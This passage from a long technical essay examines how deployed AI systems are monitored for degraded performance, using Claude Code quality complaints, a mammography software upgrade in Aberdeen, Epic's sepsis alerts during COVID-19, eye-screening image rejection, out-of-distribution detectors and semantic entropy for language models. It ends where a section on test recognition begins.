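Many users had suspected Anthropic of quietly cutting quality to save computing power. The company denied this both times, and told Fortune (2026) that the Claude Code problems had "specific technical causes" and that the fixes were in place. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were based on real problems, but that the models themselves had not caused them. That seems right, although Anthropic did lower the reasoning effort on purpose, and said so at the time. Users could not tell from the answers whether they were seeing a deliberate saving of computing power or a bug. When a standard fails, a chemistry laboratory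 sets aside the results obtained since the last one that passed. Users could not do this because they had no standards of their own.

There is little independent evidence on whether the second set of remedies worked. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code completed about 65% of SWE-Bench-Pro tasks for a month with Opus 4.7, then fell to about 52%. Brown considers this a real decline because it is statistically significant at the 5% level. But running such a test every day for 95 days would produce about five false alarms on average, and a single day's result of 52% on 50 tasks would be only slightly unusual. A whole week near 52% would be much stronger evidence, but Brown gives a figure only for the latest day. Brown also has an interest in the finding, because he or she sells a service for switching between models.

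Frequent releases make all of this harder. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 versions between 20 April and 18 September 2026, roughly six a week. At $2 to $3 a task, a paired test with 1,740 tasks would cost a customer $3,500 to $5,200 for each version, and the next version would usually arrive within two days. A customer who needs the validation to stay current would do better to keep using one version of the program, where Anthropic allows it, and test a new one before switching. Even then, Anthropic can change the servers and the model without any update on the customer's machine.

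## Breast-screening and sepsis software after hospital conditions changed

Anthropic's faults came from changes to its own software. In a hospital, an AI model can start to give worse results even if its developer changes nothing, because someone upgrades a machine that supplies its images or because different patients arrive. A machine upgrade affected breast-screening software in Scotland, and a change in patients affected a sepsis alarm in the United States. In both cases, the number of people the software flagged rose sharply, long before anyone could know how many of them were really ill.

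### An upgrade to the mammography machines

The UK's breast-screening programme X-rays women aged about 50 to 70 every three years. Two people read each mammogram, a third settles disagreements, and the service recalls a woman for further tests if cancer seems possible. Researchers in Aberdeen tested whether commercial software called Mia would work in their region. They ran it on 55,916 mammograms taken between April 2016 and March 2019 and compared its results with the recorded diagnoses, without affecting any woman's care.

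Mia gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. Its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117. At this threshold Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. The threshold was the main problem, because Mia still ranked the women well. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than one without it, was 0.95. Kheiron had evaluated Mia on an older Hologic machine, but not on this model, the Selenia Dimensions.

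Kheiron then used some of the local data to set a threshold of 0.2938. The researchers plotted the new recall rate by month and found that it jumped on four of the five machines, at different dates. The image file headers showed that each jump followed an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, had no upgrade. Mia stayed the same throughout.

| | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
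|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Share of cancers the first reader flagged | 85.4% | 87.9% |

The upgrade had changed the images in some way that made no obvious difference to people but raised Mia's scores. This was an input shift, even though the women being screened were much the same as before.

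Kheiron set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. On 45,444 mammograms kept aside for testing, these reduced the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%, which would have avoided about 16,000 recalls. Mia would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, 21 fewer than at the original threshold. The first human reader flagged 261 cancers with a recall rate of 5.4%.

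Recalibration needed data that a service would not have had just after the upgrade. The upgraded machines had imaged so few women with cancer that the researchers had to add 35 cancer cases to make the second threshold more stable.

### Why scores can reveal a change before any diagnosis

Screening found cancer in only 450 of the women, or 0.8%, so the distribution of scores depends almost entirely on women without cancer. Suppose Mia normally recalls 110 women in every 1,000 and the number rises to 300. About eight of the 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, so even a doubling of the cancer rate would explain only about eight of the 190 extra recalls.

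A change this large is also quick to detect. Among 100 women, Mia would normally recall about 11, with a standard deviation of three, so 30 recalls would be about six standard deviations too many. A machine that images 300 women a month would image 100 in ten days. Detecting a fall in the share of cancers flagged, say from 91% to 80%, takes far longer. By the same formula as for Claude's programming tasks, the service would need about 160 cancers before the change and 160 after it. Each period would have to cover roughly 20,000 women, or a little over a year of screening on all five machines.

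The service has to plot each machine's recall rate separately. The upgrades happened at different times, so a combined rate would have risen slowly and looked more like a gradual change in the women being screened.

A recall rate can also rise because the mix of women being screened has changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports UK data in which the first human reader recalled 11.8% of women attending for the first time but only 5.5% of women overall. A month with many first-time attenders could therefore raise the recall rate without any fault. Checking the human readers' recall rate helps to distinguish a change in the women from a fault. In Aberdeen it hardly changed while Mia's roughly tripled, which points to the images or the software.

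A steady distribution is much weaker evidence that the scores are correct. If a filing error gave every woman the score of the woman after her, the distribution would stay the same even though the results were worthless. A fault that lowered only the scores of women with cancer would also barely change the distribution, because it would affect so few scores.

### Phantoms, stored mammograms and image headers

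Technicians test mammography machines with a phantom, a plastic block that imitates breast tissue and contains details of known size. If they also sent its image to the AI and recorded the score, a change in that score could reveal a software upgrade like the one in Aberdeen, because the new software would process the phantom's image too. But the phantom lacks much of the varied texture of real breasts, so both the machine and the AI may process it differently. Laboratory scientists call a control material commutable if the measuring system responds to it as it does to real samples. Without evidence that the phantom is commutable, a steady phantom score is little evidence that the women's scores are steady.

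A fixed set of stored mammograms has the opposite weakness. The images show real women with known diagnoses, but they do not pass through the machine again, so Mia would have given them the same scores before and after the upgrade.

Stored images are better for detecting a change in the AI. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen et al. (2026) ran two versions of the program Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, so any difference in scores had to come from the program. A smaller set can also work. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 mammograms from PERFORMS, a UK quality scheme, and 1,258 human readers had also assessed them.

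A better test of a machine upgrade would start from the raw detector images, which each manufacturer processes in its own way before a radiologist sees them. If a service kept a few hundred raw images and could process them with both the old and the new software, it could compare the AI's scores for the same women before the upgrade reached any patient. However, the NHS programme doesn't routinely keep raw images because of the storage cost, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025).

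Aberdeen had an even simpler option, because the image headers already contained the software version. A rule that withheld Mia's result for any version without validation evidence would have taken effect at the first mammogram after each upgrade. The rule needs no statistics or diagnoses, but it works only if the manufacturer records every relevant change in the header.

### Recalibration by recall rate in London

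The Aberdeen researchers found the jump years later. Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem while their system was running. They tested Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting its results affect anyone's care. They had set the initial thresholds on older data, mostly from 2016.

After about two weeks, the AI had recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so the researchers used the recall rate as a proxy and raised the thresholds, aiming to bring the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. They succeeded at one service, where the AI recalled 6.7% and the first reader 4.7%. At the other, the AI still recalled 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the first reader.

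Newer machines were probably part of the cause. In the study's older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. But the human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of cases had changed. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared general and device-specific thresholds on three machines in Switzerland. The data contained only 130 cancers, an average of 43 per machine, so thresholds based on them are bound to be imprecise.

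Setting the threshold by recall rate is risky for another reason. An operator can always reach the target by moving the threshold, even if the AI has become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. In London the AUROC stayed at 0.98, which is reassuring, but the researchers could calculate it only after the cancers found at screening had been confirmed. The information arrives in stages:

| Information | Typical delay after screening |
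|---|---|
| AI score | 18 minutes |
| First human reader's decision | 2 days |
| Cancers found as a result of the screening | Up to 3 months |
| Cancers found between screenings or at the next one | Up to 39 months |

Of the 2,001 cancers in the study's older data, screening found 876 at the time, 336 appeared before the next appointment, and the next screening found 789. Some of these later cancers were probably too small to see on the first mammogram, but nobody can count the ones the AI missed until they appear.

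### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, offers a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of six or more triggered an alert.

Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts caused by changes in the patients during the pandemic. They write that the usual relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed. That would be both an input shift, because more patients had a fever, and a concept shift, because the same fever was now more likely to come from a virus. One of the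 letter's authors chaired the committee that made the decision, but the letter has no figures on how many alerts were wrong.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used a threshold of six in every system, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the weeks to each system's first COVID-19 case.

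| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

A control chart of the share of patients with an alert would have shown the change a week earlier than a chart of the number of alerts. The share averaged 9.1% over the nine weeks up to and including the first case, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the following week's 10.6% would have been outside limits of three standard deviations. The number of alerts was still within its limit that week because the hospitals were emptying. Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, following complaints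 from nurses. A chart of the share might have given a warning one or two weeks earlier, although a single hospital's figures would vary more than the average of 24.

The chart could not show whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which sent relatively healthy patients home. Even if none of the 3,500 absent patients would have triggered an alert, removing them would have raised the original alert rate only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), which accounts for less than half of the rise to 20.5%. The rest came from sicker patients, false alerts, or both, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that even accurate alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Michigan therefore had good reason to pause the alerts without knowing whether the model had become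 less accurate.

### The Epic model was inaccurate before the pandemic

Michigan researchers had already collected evidence that the model performed badly there before COVID-19. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these sepsis cases (67%), despite raising alerts in 6,971 stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

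Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan validation, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered its definition too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

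The timing of the predictions matters even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated the AUROC in three ways for 77,582 Michigan hospital stays:

- 0.87 with every prediction up to discharge;
- 0.62 with only the predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis;
- 0.47 with only the predictions made before there was any sign that clinicians had begun to treat or test for sepsis.

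The sepsis model's inputs included clinicians' orders, so part of its apparent accuracy came from clinicians having already recognised the illness. An alert at that stage gives them little new information.

These results show the difference between a model that was poor from the start and one that deteriorated. In the weeks before the pandemic, the share of patients with an alert was steady at about 9%, and a monitor would have raised no alarm even though the model was missing most cases of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues' data run to December 2020, yet their middle figure of 0.62 is almost the same as the earlier 0.63. This is some evidence against a large, lasting decline at Michigan, though a few bad weeks in April could easily disappear in an average over more than two years.

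### Waiting for a reliable diagnosis of sepsis

Sepsis can be confirmed much sooner than a missed breast cancer, but still too late to check an alert when it appears. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as having sepsis if the records showed a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction up to 24 hours after it. A suspected infection required a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A hospital that uses this definition has to wait at least a day for some results. Automatic labels also don't always match the diagnosis of a doctor who reads the full record.

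The alerts can also influence the labels. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition, and the alert then looks correct. A patient whom nobody notices or treats doesn't count as a case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the new model came into use, so this effect was probably not large in their study.

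In the meantime, hospitals can monitor inputs and outputs, which are available immediately. For the sepsis model, these would include the share of patients with a fever, the number of missing laboratory results and the distribution of scores. A sudden change is a reason to review some patient records by hand, much as a laboratory looks for the cause when a control standard fails.

### Data drift in chest X-rays

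*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared these two kinds of monitoring, using a model for detecting 14 kinds of finding in chest X-rays. The 239,235 X-rays were taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Software extracted the correct labels from the radiologists' reports.

To detect drift without labels, they used a separate neural network to reduce each X-ray to 512 numbers and added the model's 14 outputs. They compared older and newer X-rays using the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that Gao and colleagues used for text. In the pandemic analysis, each comparison used 500 images from each of two periods. The periods were 30 days apart and normally lasted 30 days each.

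The average AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave of COVID-19, so performance monitoring showed nothing unusual. The drift test flagged the change, but late. The method probably caused part of the delay, since the researchers had to use longer time windows when too few patients came for X-rays.

The stable AUROC does not show whether the model could identify COVID-19, because the disease was not among the 14 findings. When the researchers raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, which hid larger changes in the results for individual findings.

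The drift test also had weaknesses. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. With 500 images, the test never detected an increase in the share of men, even one of 50%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays, and clinicians would by then have used the model's results on all of them.

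Even a hospital that regularly checks results against correct labels can benefit from drift detection. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts for men are false, as are 25% of its alerts for women. A hospital with nine men for every woman reviews a monthly sample of 90 men and 10 women, and finds that 9.7% of alerts are false. If the hospital's proportions of men and women reverse, the true figure becomes 23.3%, but a sample with the old proportions still gives 9.7%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a drift alarm should prompt the hospital to redraw its sample.

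The main objection to drift tests is that many of the changes they detect do no harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) examines this problem for chest X-rays, along with what action is justified when monitors disagree. A hospital could reasonably review a labelled sample after a drift alarm, but switching off a useful model because of the alarm alone would often be a mistake.

### The revised Epic model and monitoring in 2026

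Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

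The threshold each hospital needed still differed. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported a similar result in 31,951 hospital stays, with six false alerts for every true one. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have the same trouble Aberdeen had with Mia's threshold.

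Routine monitoring is still uncommon. Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that few reports describe practical experience of monitoring such tools. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), a feasibility study of a shared monitoring service for radiology, describes current practice as largely manual and reactive, relying heavily on informal complaints and later audits. Finlayson and colleagues recommended in 2021 that hospitals tell the people responsible for AI about every change to equipment or software that supplies a model with data. Following that recommendation would have alerted them to the mammography upgrade at almost no cost.

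Monitoring becomes harder if AI replaces the human reader, because the comparison that was informative in Aberdeen is no longer possible. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists should read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. The sample would have to be large. If the AI overlooks something important in one of every 1,000 such X-rays, radiologists would need to read about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

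## Eye-screening software that refuses poor images

Counting recalls or alerts, as in Aberdeen and Michigan, can reveal a shift in the inputs only after the software has issued results for many patients. Software for diabetic eye screening checks each patient's photographs first and gives no result if they are too poor to read. This check resembles the chemists' sample suitability assessment.

The software screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Screening and early treatment can more than halve the risk of going blind from it, but many countries have too few specialists to examine everyone's eyes.

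### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to 10 weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

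Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses used the software in 11 Thai clinics, watching the screening and interviewing staff over eight months. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

Rejecting poor images made sense because the software might otherwise have cleared a patient who was going blind. Google's earlier accuracy study in Thailand, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), analysed 25,326 gradable images, so it provided no evidence about accuracy on ungradable ones.

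But when the software rejected an image, the clinic told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated because they thought some of the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit them. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because an on-the-spot referral might cause them hardship. The rejection rate may therefore understate how much the check reduced the number of people screened.

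In response, the researchers arranged for eye specialists to review rejected images together with the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed the trip had to make it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

A later study at nine Thai sites found the software accurate. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, report that it flagged 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while specialists who checked the same images flagged 84.8%. But rejection remained a problem. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images in that study were rejected.

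### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of it on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Ordinary staff with four hours of training took four photographs of each patient. Abràmoff led the company behind IDx-DR, but a reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the reference diagnoses, using wider photographs taken by expert photographers.

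IDx-DR has a separate image-quality algorithm that checks the focus, colour, exposure and area of the retina in view. It reports within seconds whether the images are good enough, so the operator can retake poor ones while the patient is still there. If the retakes keep failing, the software recommends eye drops to widen the pupils.

Of 852 patients with a reference diagnosis, 819 (96.1%) got a result. The trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2%, which is the share of patients with the disease that the software flagged, and a specificity of 90.7%, the share of patients without it that the software cleared. These figures include statistical adjustments, so they differ slightly from the raw counts:

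| IDx-DR's output | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| No result | 10 | 23 |

Both percentages leave out the 33 patients without a result. If a clinic sends all of them to a specialist, it refers 183 of the 208 patients with the disease (88.0%) but clears only 556 of the 644 healthy patients (86.3%). If it sends the 33 home without follow-up, it refers only 173 of the 208 (83.2%). A buyer therefore needs to know the system's sensitivity, its specificity and how many patients get no result.

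The last of these depends heavily on how a clinic uses the software. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. They used no eye drops and did not let staff retake photographs that the software rejected. Only 63.4% of patients got a result. The software rejected the photographs of 26.1%, and staff could not get a full set from the other 10.5%. In the American trial, 64.7% of patients completed the photographs at the first attempt and 23.6% needed drops. Most of the gap in coverage probably comes from the use of drops and retakes, although the patients differed too.

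The software also rejects photographs from some groups of patients more often than others. The German patients who received a diagnosis from IDx-DR averaged 46 years old, while those whose photographs it rejected averaged 61. It rejected photographs from about 60% of patients with a documented cataract, and staff could not get full images from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. The patients without a result therefore included many who most needed an examination.

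The rejection rate also depends on the operator. One medical student's rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, and was 18.8% after a break of more than six months. A clinic could plot the rate for each camera and staff member, because a sudden rise may mean a dirty lens or a new colleague who needs training.

### Coverage and error

Abstention can reduce errors, but it also reduces coverage, the share of inputs that get a result. In a hypothetical screening of 1,000 patients, the software gives the wrong result for 5% of the 800 with clear photographs, 20% of the 150 with mediocre ones and 40% of the 50 with bad ones.

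| Photographs refused | Coverage | Wrong results | Error rate among results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90 | 9.0% |
| Bad | 95% | 70 | 7.4% |
| Bad and mediocre | 80% | 40 | 5.0% |

The stricter check nearly halves the error rate, but it withholds 200 results, 150 of which would have been correct. The clinic therefore gives up three correct results for every error it avoids.

Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on the kind of error and on what happens next. Suppose 40 of the 200 refused patients have the disease. If forced to guess, the software would miss 12 of them and wrongly flag 38 healthy patients, so the clinic would refer 66 people. By refusing and referring all 200, the clinic finds the 12 missed cases but adds 134 trips, or about 11 for each case. That might be acceptable if the specialist is down the corridor. It's much harder to justify if the trip costs a day's wages,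 and the clinic will find fewer of the 12 cases if patients are less willing to travel for a blurred photograph than for a positive result. The proposed European rules for AI in drug manufacturing also allow an "undecided" outcome, and there too it matters who deals with the undecided cases.

### Sharp images that the software was not validated for

A photograph can be in focus and still be unsuitable. In the IDx-DR trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 patients with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues had not designed the trial to test for these diseases, so these were not failures of the software at its intended task. But a patient who hears "not detected" may think their eyes are healthy.

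Patients can also differ from those whose images were used to train the software. Younger people's retinas are often more reflective, and software can mistake the reflections for signs of disease. Retinal Physician reports that public retinal datasets have no representative images for nearly half of the world's population, and that fewer than 20% of these datasets include patient demographics.

Some of these cases can be identified without analysing the image. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and a receptionist can check both conditions in the patient's record. This is the same kind of rule as withholding a mammography result when the image header shows an untested software version. Checking the record can't identify a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet, because the only evidence of it is in the image.

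### Confidence scores and distance

For these cases, researchers have tried using the neural network itself. They call an unfamiliar input "out-of-distribution", meaning it comes from a different population than the training data.

The basic method uses a confidence score. A classifier gives each possible class a number, z, and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

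If a network assigns the numbers 4, 1 and 0 to "no disease", "mild" and "severe", these convert to probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% after rounding. The highest, 94%, is the confidence score. With the numbers 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6, the score is only 42%, and an operator with an acceptance limit of 80% would refuse to issue the result. This simple method does about as well as most of the more elaborate ones.

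But the probabilities have to add up to one even if none of the classes is right. A distance-based detector tries to avoid this problem by looking at the features, the network's internal numbers for the image. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = smallest value, over all classes c, of (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ

Here f is the list of features for the new image, μ_c is the average of those features for class c in the training data, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. This distance is the same kind as the T-squared used in near-infrared testing, but it is measured to the nearest class average instead of to a single centre.

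A network might have two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Healthy eyes centre on (0, 0) and diseased eyes on (6, 0). A strange photograph at (0, 8) has a squared distance of 0² + (8/2)² = 16 from the healthy centre and 6² + (8/2)² = 52 from the diseased one. About 95% of healthy eyes have a squared distance of less than 6.0 from their own centre, so the detector refuses the photograph. A classifier that calculates its probabilities from the same distances uses only the difference between 16 and 52, so it would call the eye healthy with odds of more than 60 million to one.

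### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that refining either method won't make it reliable. An operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different population. Both methods can give a misleading answer because the confidence score measures how unsure the network is about which of its classes to choose, and the distance measures how unusual the features are.

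A network only needs to learn the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise cats, aeroplanes and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

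Even when the features capture the difference, the detector cannot determine which ones matter. Using only the most useful features improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but Li and colleagues had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose them. The best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

Confidence scores don't reliably show whether an image is familiar to the network. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects and so have several correct labels, which lowers the scores even though the images are familiar. Unfamiliar images also often get high scores. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with limits that accepted 95% of familiar images, and on average these limits also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones.

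They also examine the usual remedies:

- Several networks can vote, with disagreement as the warning. But the more familiar data the networks learn from, the more they agree, including on unfamiliar inputs.
- Developers can train the network to be unsure about a collection of strange images. This helped with most of the unfamiliar datasets they tried, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
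- They can add a class for "anything else". In one test the examples for this class were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger networks do better, but slowly. On a difficult test, even the largest had over 5% error that no detector using its features could remove.

Modelling how common each input is and refusing the rare ones can fail, though it may seem more direct. In a simple example from the paper, familiar inputs have an average of 0 and unfamiliar ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are then equally rare among familiar inputs. But −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar group as from the unfamiliar one, while 2 is about seven times as likely to come from the unfamiliar group. Telling the two values apart requires some idea of what the unfamiliar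 inputs look like.

I find little in the newer work that overturns this argument, but some of the bad results may come from bad tests.

 

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that the "unfamiliar" part of one widely used benchmark included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, because a faulty benchmark can be repaired, unlike a detector that measures the wrong thing.

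The argument rules out a general guarantee, but a detector can still be useful for particular inputs. A limit that lets through 60% of unfamiliar images still stops the other 40%, though it also refuses one ordinary image in twenty. An eye clinic also knows some of the unfamiliar images it is likely to receive, such as images of children's eyes, images showing other common diseases and images from a new model of camera. It can collect examples and measure how many the detector stops, much as Wise and Roginski set limits from simulated faults. The clinic would learn little about how the detector handles a disease that nobody thought to include.

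An unfamiliar input is not always a reason to refuse, either. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to work on images from another hospital, and a detector that flags all of them would discard good results.

### Disagreement among a language model's answers

A language model has no short list of classes, so its confidence is harder to define. One option is to use the probabilities of its next token. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes a sentence about the Bank of Canada's interest rates with "raise" (60%), "cut" (30%) or "hold" (10%). Here the uncertainty is about the facts, but a model may also split its probability between "yearly" and "annually", which makes no difference to the reader.

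Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning instead. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of answers in one group. Say an operator asks ten times how often a person with diabetes and healthy eyes should have an eye examination. Seven answers mean "every year", two mean "every two years" and one means "every six months". The entropy is

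−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. For ten answers, it ranges from zero, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each has a different meaning.

Ten identical answers have zero entropy even if all ten are wrong. A tax assistant that repeats last year's rate ten times would therefore pass, so this check can't detect a concept shift that the model hasn't learned. High entropy can be misleading too, because a vague question may have several good answers. Li and colleagues found the same two failures in image classifiers.

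The grouping can also go wrong. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tests detectors in several languages. It converts each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose lists have a similarity above 0.75, a limit the researchers chose with the help of native speakers. An operator who works in another language, or with answers that differ only in a date or a dose, would have to check that the grouping still works.

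Recent research concentrates on confident errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests whether semantic entropy misses them. It takes 25 answers to each prompt and checks whether each one supports, contradicts or ignores a particular claim. If all 25 support a false claim, the entropy is zero, so there is no warning.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a different score for cases in which semantic entropy indicates confidence, and reports an AUROC more than 13% better there. The gain is real, but the baseline is low. Among questions with an entropy of exactly zero, semantic entropy cannot rank one answer above another, so its AUROC is 0.5. Adding even 13 percentage points would raise it to 0.63, and many wrong answers would still be rated safer than correct ones.

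An operator can test how well a low score predicts errors by using questions with known answers. If 700 of 1,000 questions get unanimous answers and 35 of those are wrong, while 120 of the other 300 are wrong, refusing the 300 cuts the error rate from 15.5% to 5% at 70% coverage. Each question needs several answers instead of one, which multiplies the cost of running the model. Even the strictest limit misses the 35 unanimous errors. To find them, the operator has to compare the answers with an outside source, such as the current medical guideline or tax table.

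## Language models that recognise a test

A check that uses questions with known answers assumes that the system handles them as it handles real work. Clinical laboratories have learned to doubt the same assumption about their control materials, because some are not commutable, meaning that they react differently from patients' samples.

### A control that passed while patients' results were wrong

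Manufacturers need large amounts of control material that keeps for months, so they pool blood samples, add substances to reach useful concentrations, and stabilise or freeze-dry the mixture. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* explains that this processing can alter a protein's structure and that an additive can interfere with the measurement.

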